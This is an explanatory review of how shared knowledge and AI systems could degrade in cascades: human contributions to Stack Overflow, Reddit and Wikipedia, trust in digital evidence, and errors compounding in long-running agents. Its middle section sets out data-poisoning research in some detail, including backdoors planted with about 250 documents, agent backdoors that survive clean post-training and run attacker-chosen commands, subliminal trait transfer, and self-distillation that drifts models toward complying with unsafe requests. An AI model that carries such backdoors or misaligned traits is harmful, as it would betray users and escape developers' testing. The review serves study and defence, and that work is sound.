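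They also expect AI advice to get worse in fields where general knowledge has collapsed, and suggest testing for this. The test would suit their version of the argument better than the original, because Acemoglu and colleagues' equations keep AI accuracy constant.

### What AI adds to general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into public documentation.

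Mathematics now provides a much stronger counterexample to the assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A published theorem is general knowledge that later mathematicians can build on, whether a person or an AI proved it.

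In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues add a constant AI contribution to the stock of knowledge each period, so zero knowledge is no longer a steady state. With a drift variance of 0.1 and no human effort, a contribution of 1 unit holds the stock at 2.7, and 5 units hold it at 5. They expect such contributions where a machine can check the results, as in games, the search for algorithms, and formal proofs.

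The success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about fields where checking is slow. A proof checker cannot test advice about how a new tax rule works in practice or how patients tolerate a new combination of drugs. Somebody has to observe what happens and report it. In the extended model, better advice still reduces human effort, even with AI's contribution. The number of proved theorems could grow while fewer people understood them. How much that would matter depends on whether people still need that understanding to make decisions.

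### An archive that people and AI both write

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model something closer to Wikipedia. They track the size and quality of a shared archive, the skill of people and of AI, and the number of questions people ask AI. The archive's size, K, changes at the rate

dK/dt = α_H × H + α_A × Q × g(a) − δ × K

- H is human skill, and α_H is how much people contribute per unit of skill.
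- Q is the volume of AI queries, and α_A is how much text each query generates for the archive.
- g(a) is the admission gate, the share of AI text that moderators let in when its accuracy is a.
- δ is the rate at which material disappears or becomes obsolete.

The share of AI text that moderators admit rises gradually with its accuracy, a, according to g(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(a − a₀))), where a₀ is the accuracy at which they admit half the text and κ sets how sharply they enforce that threshold. If κ is 10 and the text is 60% accurate, moderators admit 73% of it when a₀ is 0.5 and 12% when a₀ is 0.8.

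Nettasinghe and Zhao simulate nine regimes. Without AI, the archive grows slowly. A modest amount of AI text speeds up growth but slightly lowers quality, and a stricter gate on new material gives a smaller but better archive. When AI writes most of the new material, quality and AI skill fall. When people learn more from AI than from the archive, human skill levels off below its healthy level. When both conditions hold, archive quality, human skill and AI skill decline together. In the remaining three regimes, a stricter gate accompanies a recovery, heavy training on user feedback keeps AI improving while the archive gets worse, and a loose gate produces repeated booms and slumps.

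Nettasinghe and Zhao acknowledge that the boundaries between these regimes depend on parameters they chose. The effect of AI text depends largely on one choice, which was to set AI accuracy equal to the archive's quality multiplied by a skill factor that can never exceed 0.73 in the simulations. AI text is therefore always worse than the archive's average, and admitting it always lowers quality. The model excludes the possibility of an AI system that corrects errors in the archive.

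The simulated rescue is also weaker evidence for strict gates than it appears. The run with the stricter gate also has five times the human contribution rate of the collapsing run and a lower AI rate, so the rescue can't be attributed to the gate alone. All nine runs start from the same conditions, and none restores healthy conditions after a collapse, so they don't test whether the damage would persist.

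Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the equation for archive size to English Wikipedia for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human coefficient, α_H, fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96. They read this as AI text replacing human contributions. But they used page views as a stand-in for AI queries and didn't measure AI text. The fit shows a change in how the number of new pages relates to editors and traffic, which could have other causes. They call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test.

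*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents another model and reports a critical level of dependence on AI beyond which human thinking, data quality and AI capability settle at a poor level. For any fixed level of dependence, the simulated equations are linear and have one steady state, which is always stable. The "critical threshold" is where a smooth decline bends most sharply, so it is not a tipping point.

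### What happened on Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow provides the clearest evidence of a fall in contributions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with other websites and estimated that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Xue and colleagues (2026) compared activity within Stack Overflow and found an average fall of 14%, reaching 27.9% over time, though an earlier version of their study estimated a fall of 2.6%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that newer users account for most of the decline, while experienced contributors have stayed.

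Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared. They used AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total to about 7%, and intermediate ones from 53% to 35%. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Subjects with many existing questions also lost share to rarer ones. This shift didn't appear when the researchers repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022.

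These percentages are shares, so they don't show that people asked more advanced questions than before. If the total number of questions fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too, even though their share rose.

The people who write answers also changed their behaviour. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compares trends in Stack Overflow users' activity in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and wrote more answers. Those answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share. The study had no control group unaffected by the release, so other changes in the same year could explain part of the result.

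Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion communities, shows no such decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) studied 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computer trouble, and 90 hobby communities. It compared posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release with posts in the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

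They also repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, which showed that an old trend can easily look like an effect of AI. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby groups after the release, but they had already been shrinking at about the same rate for at least five years. This is a good reason to be cautious about the exact size of the Stack Overflow estimates, but it doesn't show that AI played no part in Stack Overflow's decline.

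AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the AI share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding a decline of 8.3%, which an earlier study found on Reddit, would have required a difference of 5.1 points. That is above their estimate but within the margin of error for three of the four AI models they used to calibrate the detector. For replies, their detectors couldn't reliably identify text from two of the four models, so the evidence that people still ask each other questions is stronger than the evidence that people still answer them.

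The evidence about Wikipedia is thinner. According to Kim and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that page views and edits fell more for articles that closely overlapped with ChatGPT's answers. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote that study, so it isn't fully independent support for their model.

### Fewer questions, or less knowledge?

The number of questions can fall without any loss of knowledge. If a thousand beginners ask how to sort a list, the first good answer helps everyone and the next 999 add very little. Much of the decline that Han and colleagues found could be of this kind, since it was concentrated in easy questions on well-covered subjects, and the old answers are still online.

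The loss would be more serious if nobody published solutions to new problems. So far, the remaining activity on Stack Overflow suggests this isn't happening. Kim and colleagues found that established answerers were asking more about new and fast-growing topics. In Han and colleagues' data, for instance, the share of questions about using OpenAI's models in software rose from 0.008% to 0.150%.

Knowledge can also move out of public view without disappearing. Kallel and El Louadi note that people may now do the same reasoning in private chats or company wikis, which a count of public posts would miss. This move can still do much of the same harm to the commons as losing the knowledge. A fix that exists only in a chat log helps the person who asked, and perhaps the company that owns the chatbot, but other people can't find, correct or build on it.

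Losing newer users may matter more than losing questions, because some of those users would have become the next experts. Researchers could test this by following newly released software and recording how long each common problem takes to get a correct public answer. An increase in that time would be better evidence of lost knowledge than any count of posts.

### Will people stop believing digital evidence?

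People can also lose shared knowledge by ceasing to believe it. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), Ferrara argues that once anyone can produce convincing fakes, societies may rationally start to discount all digital evidence, even when it is genuine. Liars benefit because they can dismiss real recordings as fakes. According to *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), the argument depends on checking evidence coming to require far more resources than forging it.

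An example with invented numbers shows why the discounting would be rational. A rumour is as likely to be true as false, and if it is true, a video of the event surfaces half the time. If forgers produce a video for only 1% of false rumours, seeing one raises the probability that the rumour is true from 50% to 98%. If they produce one for 25% of false rumours, seeing a video raises the probability only to 67%, and if they produce one for 50%, it leaves the probability unchanged.

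In this example, the value of video declines smoothly, without a threshold. A feedback loop could still form if people with genuine footage stopped publishing it because nobody believed them. Fakes would then make up a larger share of published video, and people would have even less reason to believe what they see. The strength of that loop is unknown.

However, viewers don't have to treat all videos alike. Camera makers and platforms have begun to adopt C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file, and Google has built it into its Pixel phone cameras. A signature shows where a video came from, so people can distrust unsigned videos while still believing signed ones from a source they know. It doesn't show whether the video is truthful.

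The available measurements address a narrower question than Ferrara's prediction. Loth and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers trusted a text less when told that AI had written it. The effect was smaller among readers who knew more about AI. The experiment concerns labelled AI text, whereas testing Ferrara's prediction would require showing people genuine recordings over several years and tracking whether they became less willing to believe them.

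### AI contagion in social networks

False information can also circulate between people and AI. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a society whose members pass errors to one another and learn from an AI system, which in turn trains on what they say. In the long run the model reduces to two equations:

e(t+1) = m × e(t) + b × q(t)

q(t+1) = γ × q(t) + (1 − γ) × e(t)

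- e is the average error in what people believe, and q is the error in what AI tells them.
- m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α is the strength with which errors pass between people. Here μ is the share of information that comes from AI, α is how much people amplify errors when they pass them on, and δ is the share they correct or forget.
- b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ) is the strength with which errors pass from AI to people, where κ is the share of AI errors that a regulator filters out.
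- γ is the weight of older data in the AI system's training.

Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. Bos and Bosi conclude that a society that relies more on AI needs more filtering to stay stable, but their formula doesn't support this. Without AI, errors die out if α(1 − δ) is below 1. If that holds, m + b stays below 1 at any level of AI use, even with no filtering.

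AI can stabilise an unstable society in this model. If people amplify errors by a factor of 1.2 and correct 10% of them, the combined factor without AI is 1.08, so errors grow. If half of all information then comes from unfiltered AI, the factor falls to 0.99 and errors die out. This happens because the AI system only averages its old errors with society's, while people amplify theirs. An AI system that exaggerated the errors it learned could have the opposite effect, so whether AI stabilises society depends on the same unmeasured quantity as in model collapse.

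*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a threshold in how quickly an AI system updates on people's beliefs. Above that threshold, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions. This limits what designers can achieve, but it doesn't mean that a society would reach a tipping point once updating passed that speed.

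### Feedback, threshold and persistence

The feedback is plausible but unmeasured. Less general knowledge could make learning less rewarding, and Kim and colleagues describe a simpler loop in which contributors lose interest as the people who used to help them leave. Stack Overflow's decline is consistent with both, but it could also have happened if each user independently switched to a chatbot. Reddit's steady numbers suggest that any such loop isn't strong everywhere. For trust, there is a reasonable argument for feedback but no estimate of its loop gain.

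Only the knowledge-collapse model has a threshold that follows from people's incentives, and that threshold exists only if people respond unusually strongly to a falling reward. A small inflow of knowledge from committed experts or from AI can remove the threshold. Han and colleagues' data show a shift in the mix of questions that continued over three years, without a sudden break that would suggest a threshold. Different subjects could still tip at different times, particularly small ones that depend on a few contributors.

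Persistence is clearest in the model. A community whose stock has fallen to 0.2 would keep declining under the table's 20% cut in the reward for learning, but it would recover if the full reward returned. Below 0.07, it wouldn't recover even with the full reward. But with a drift variance of 0.1, a stock of 1 would take at least 130 periods to fall that far, so people would have a long time to respond if they noticed the decline.

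Old posts remain available, and people can start publishing again whenever they have a reason to. Replacing experts takes much longer because newcomers need years of practice and someone to learn from. On Abrams and colleagues' scale, a drop in posting looks reversible with intervention, while the loss of a generation of experts would be practically difficult to reverse.

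## Data poisoning of the web and how long it lasts

Shared knowledge can decline because people stop adding to it, and attackers can also corrupt it deliberately through data poisoning. They often try to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A single attack can do lasting harm to a model, but a cascade would require poisoned models to poison others.

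### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A page can influence a chatbot through training or through search. In training, a crawler copies the page into an archive, software extracts the readable text, and filters throw out most of that text before a developer trains a model on the rest. Deleting the page afterward doesn't remove what the model learned from it. In search, the chatbot looks up the page while composing an answer. This doesn't change the model, so any bad answers the page caused stop once it disappears or the search engine no longer returns it.

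Most of what outsiders write on other people's websites never reaches AI training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by planting comments in saved copies of pages, so that nothing harmful reached the live web. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 72% of the comments, and the filters behind one open dataset kept 5.5% of the pages that still carried them. Multiplied together, these figures give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section, and a comment that does get onto a page has about a 4% chance.

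Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of a crawl is still more than Wikipedia's share of the same dataset, 0.067%. That comparison assumes an attacker tries to poison every page in the crawl. The number of poisoned documents a model must be trained on for an attack to work is a more useful measure.

### The same dose for models of every size

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor they tried to create would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every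 model size with 250 documents but not with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. Reaching 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. More clean data did not weaken the attack, so an attacker's task doesn't get harder as training sets grow.

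Graf and colleagues got results consistent with this finding when they planted a preference for one company over a rival in the same share (0.001%) of each model's training data. The poison shifted the answers of a model with 65 million parameters by 3 percentage points, and those of a model with 1.3 billion by 11. The larger model had seen 20 times as much poison, though it may also have learned more from each example.

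This backdoor, then, starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. That is a dose threshold inside one model, and it doesn't show whether one poisoned model can poison others. If several developers train on the same archive, the same 250 documents could affect all of their models, and the harm would be wide. But there would still be only 250 poisoned documents, and the web would be no closer to a tipping point.

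### What later training removes

After pretraining a model on web text, developers train it on smaller, selected datasets to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This second phase, post-training, might also remove a planted fault.

Souly and colleagues tested further pretraining on clean data, but not post-training. For this test they used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They poisoned the model until the trigger worked almost every time, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

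In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on poisoned data, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn them into AI agents that run commands on a computer. A trigger could still make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Some triggers were strings that appear in ordinary work, and others were rare strings that an attacker would have to put in the agent's input.

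| Study | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Switching language at a trigger | Enough to work almost every time | Weakened slowly |
| Graf and colleagues, 65 million parameters | Preferring one company, no trigger | 0.1% of tokens | About 40% of the effect left |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Preferring one company, no trigger | 0.1% of tokens | Under 15% of the effect left |
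| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Harmful command, ordinary trigger | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents | Worked on 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Harmful command, rare trigger | 0.0005% of tokens, 2,500 documents | Worked on 1.4% of prompts (one run) |

Even taken together, the two best-known results don't show that 250 documents can plant a lasting backdoor in an agent. The 92.7% figure required about 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor. With the rare trigger, success fell from 20% of prompts at the full dose to 1.4% at 2,500 documents, still ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed.

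The 92.7% figure overstates the risk in any single session. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if the backdoor went off at least once, so an average chance of 8% per try would be enough to produce that result. Their measure suits an attacker who needs one success across many users.

Even so, post-training did almost nothing to remove this backdoor. It worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. A developer who ran only the usual tests would not notice it, because the poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and, without the trigger, produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

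The studies conflict on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. The planted preference faded more in larger models, but the agents' backdoor was stronger in them, working on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. One possible reason is that a preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. That can't be the whole explanation, because the language-switching backdoor also faded in training that never used its trigger. Nobody has yet tested the same behaviour, at the same dose, across all these kinds of training.

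### When a poisoned model writes the next model's data

If a poisoned model reproduced the poison in text that later models train on, the fault could spread to them without further effort from the attacker.

Ordinary poison seldom sustains itself from one model to the next. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the examples used to train a model with 8 billion parameters, then asked it a wide range of normal questions. The poison appeared in about 1% of the answers at most, and usually in far fewer. The poisoned share of the answers was therefore at most roughly half the poisoned share of the training examples, which is a loop gain of about 0.5. The share fell because few people ask about the poisoned subject. No more than 0.24% of the questions in the collections they examined touched on it, so adding more poison to the first model wouldn't help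 the attacker much. However, an attack they designed specifically to spread usually put its poison into far more than 2% of the answers.

A falling share of poisoned documents is less reassuring if the effect depends on their number. If a developer collects a million answers from a poisoned model and 0.1% of them repeat a planted claim, the developer has 1,000 poisoned documents, four times the number used in the gibberish experiment. This worry applies more to false claims than to backdoors, because text can pass on a backdoor in this way only if it shows the trigger together with the behaviour, and a model will rarely write the trigger unless somebody supplies it.

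Poisoned data could also spread through rewriting, since some developers have models rephrase web pages to make cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims survived rewriting, while cruder kinds of poison mostly disappeared. At that rate, if each page were rewritten once per generation, about 13% of the claims would remain after five generations.

### Traits that travel in unrelated data

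A filter can look for a planted claim, but models can also pick up faults from data that doesn't mention them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

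Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, its student gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it can also transmit backdoors.

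Subliminal learning seems to work only between closely related models, which makes it less alarming on the open web than if it worked between any two. Cloud and colleagues found it only when teacher and student started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this is because the signal depends on internal features that differ from model to model. The student also has to train on the teacher's numbers, since reading them in a prompt had no effect.

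Models differ in how susceptible they are to subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma, and almost none in Ministral. A Qwen student model whose teacher expressed admiration for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a comparison student.

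Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small add-on to the model. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained the whole model, as developers do in pretraining. It also depended on the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in only 13% without them. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's output can't move a student away from a teacher with the same starting point, but the proof doesn't show that the pull toward the teacher is strong enough to matter.

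A cascade would also require the trait to keep its strength from one generation to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten student models each. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. Every answer from the original teachers mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first step, each model kept about 90% of its predecessor's rate on average, so the loop gain was about 0.9.

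These conditions favoured the trait. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three chains because a large share of the teacher's output survived the filter, and they mixed in no human text. The decline slowed in later generations, so we can't tell from ten steps whether the trait dies out or levels off. Vo and colleagues also summarise a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues (2026), in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

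A gain of 0.9 describes a single line of descent. If developers trained three new models on the output of each old one, the number of models with the trait would triple every generation, while the trait in each became weaker. A fault that weakens with each generation could therefore still become common among models that share a base. It could also be hard to detect. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual standing instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed traces of the trait.

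### A training loop that amplifies a fault

At least one way of training models on model output makes a fault grow. In self-distillation, a model learns to answer without a hint as it would with one, and the updated model then acts as teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that refused 20 harmful requests or answered them safely. They trained each model on its own answers to those requests, with a harmless remark such as "Excellent" as the hint. Over many rounds the models became less and less safe. One model's rate of compliance with the unsafe requests in a separate test rose from 31% to 97%.

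Nobody had poisoned anything, and the training started from safe answers. But adding a hint not to help prevented the decline, and harmless requests caused one when they were specially selected but not when they were chosen at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also report each model's results from the stage of training where it scored worst.

So the gradual decay seen in the owl chains does not always happen, and a small fault in a closed training process might grow. In self-distillation, one developer controls the whole process and can stop it, test the result and return to an earlier copy. The web is much more open, with text supplied by many models and a great many people.

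### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known alleged case of real-world data poisoning involves the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with falsehoods that would reach their training data or the search engines they use.

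Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less of this. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, for 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of those that cited Pravda called the claim unverified or disputed, and only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

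The two audits asked different questions and counted answers differently. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, didn't publish the full set, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own audit used five of NewsGuard's questions, five about similarly obscure claims, and three about well-known claims that reputable outlets had already debunked.

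The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the 416 answers, 160 were to NewsGuard's five questions and 21 were false. Even if all 21 had come from those five questions, their false-answer rate would have been 13%, well short of 33%. Different counting rules, chatbots or dates must account for the rest. The 5% is also less precise than one might expect from 416 answers, because each question makes up almost 8% of the sample. One more question that reliably fooled the chatbots could have more than doubled the rate. Both audits tested chatbots from early 2025, so neither figure describes today's models.

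Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations of Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited these sites came from the ten obscure questions rather than the three well-known ones. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced such citations across every kind of question. That doesn't quite follow, since a propagandist might target subjects that nobody else covers. The evidence is consistent with the network filling these gaps either deliberately or by chance.

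A chatbot that cites a page has normally found it by searching, so the citation doesn't show that the page was in the model's training data. The remedy in that case is to rank the page lower or publish something better on the subject. To show that training had been poisoned, researchers would need to find models that repeat the page's claims with search switched off, and then rule out that the models had learned the same claims from other sources.

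### Is poisoning a cascade?

Ordinary data poisoning fails the feedback test because an attacker has to make some effort to insert the poison, and most of it disappears when one model generates the next model's training data. The exceptions are attacks designed to spread and closed loops in which a model trains on its own output, but so far both have been shown only in the laboratory.

A poisoning attack built to spread from one model to the next could have a system-wide threshold. Suppose 60% of a poisoned model's answers carry the poison, and a successor becomes equally poisoned if 2% of its training data is poisoned. The poison then sustains itself if the old model's answers make up more than about 3.3% of the new model's training data, because 60% of 3.3% is 2%. A filter that caught half of the poisoned answers would double that threshold to about 6.7%. Whether the poison persists therefore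 depends on how heavily developers rely on any one model and how well they check its output. No one has measured such a threshold outside the laboratory, and the dose of 250 documents is not an estimate of it.

Poisoning most resembles the cascade model in its persistence. A backdoor can survive further training on clean data, and it stays in a model for as long as the model is in use. Archives keep copies of the poisoned pages after the originals are gone, so a developer who returns to an old archive can collect the same poison again. There is no sign of hysteresis, since a new model trained without the poisoned documents should be free of the backdoor. But it is hard to know which documents to leave out, or that there is a backdoor at all. On Abrams and colleagues' scale, known poison is reversible with intervention, in this case retraining, while undetected poison is practically difficult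 to reverse.

Developers can limit the damage without finding every backdoor. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text of a page and treating sites with open comment forms more cautiously. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving it only the access its task requires. These two safeguards work whatever the trigger is, because this kind of backdoor can do harm only by getting the agent to act.

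## Errors that spread through and between AI agents

An AI agent can do harm without a backdoor or an attacker. It may misread a file early in a task and build on the mistake for hours, or pass it to other agents that treat it as fact. For this to become a threshold cascade, each error would have to cause at least one more on average, and the damage would have to reach something other people share and persist after the run ends.

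### One agent and many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of a flawless run of N steps is 0.99^N, which falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of success drops to a chosen level s, if p is the chance of getting one step right:

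H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error rises from 69 to 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes tasks about ten times as long feasible.

This calculation contains no feedback. Every step is as hard as the one before, so long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps that can fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, warn against reading more into such failures. An agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides compounding is lowering its success rate. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, for example, or the agent may have lost track of the goal, but we can't tell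 which from the gap alone.

Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which lets them last longer than the 69-step baseline. They can also fail sooner, because one mistake can make the next more likely.

### Why recovery matters so much

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe both possibilities with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step:

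- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r;
- a contaminated run fails for good with probability b.

With q at 3%, b at 5% and no recovery, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If the recovery rate r is 25%, about 60% are.

Recovery helps this much because a contaminated run can be repaired before it fails. The share of errors that end in failure is b / (r + b), which is 100% without recovery and one in six when r is 25%. The average run length before failure is (r + b) / (q × b) + 1 / b, which rises from 53 steps without recovery to 220 with it. To last that long without recovery, the agent would have to make errors at 0.5% of steps instead of 3%.

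Wang and colleagues chose these values for illustration, and a recovery rate of 25% per step looks high for a small model. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B corrected its own mistakes in long tasks with tools. The model later recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps, and it fixed every error in about 14% of the runs that had errors. If b is 5%, a model that eventually recovers from 19% of its errors has an r of only about 1%, and its average run would last 61 steps. Larger models may do better.

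Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses separate recovery rates for malformed commands, which the software rejects, and valid commands that do the wrong thing without raising an error. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible but wrong values.

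Agents may not use evidence of an error even when it is available to them. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of these, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. They responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but never completely removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

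### When errors breed more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past mistakes make future ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, which could have been due to the growing length of the conversation alone. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the same way it began.

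Models with more than 200 billion parameters coped well with long conversations that contained no errors, but their own earlier errors still made them more likely to make new ones, an effect called self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason first. The models date from 2025, so the experiment is better evidence that this feedback can occur than of how strong it is today.

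A related problem arises when an agent retries a task with its failed attempt still in context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this as a higher error rate on the next attempt and proves that, under its assumptions, a clean restart does better.

Agents can also damage what they are working on. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python software projects. Seven AI models worked through each chain under two conditions. In one, the agent started each bug with code in which all the earlier bugs had been correctly fixed. In the other, it started with the code as its own earlier changes had left it.

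The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. The rate fell in all 21 combinations of a model with one of three ways of managing its context. Sometimes an agent had changed files it should have left alone, which broke a later fix. In other cases it had made only part of a necessary change, so later work lacked something it depended on.

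When agents kept their conversation from one bug to the next, their success rate was 36.9%, almost the same as when they didn't. Most of the harm seems to have come through the code, so clearing an agent's memory wouldn't have prevented it. Peng and colleagues point out that in one of the three set-ups, 318 of the 663 later failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code. The other 345 failures would probably have happened anyway.

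The experiment kept every change, including those that had failed their tests. A project with careful reviewers would reject some of these, so the experiment measured damage with very little repair. The chains also averaged only about three bugs, too few to show whether the damage levels off or keeps growing.

### How long a task agents can finish

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes two measures of a task's length, the number of steps it takes and the time a person would need for it. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, the best model of 2025, GPT-5, could carry out 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80% accuracy. The next best managed 432. Real work has many more ways to go wrong than adding numbers, so GPT-5 couldn't necessarily complete a 2,000-step project.

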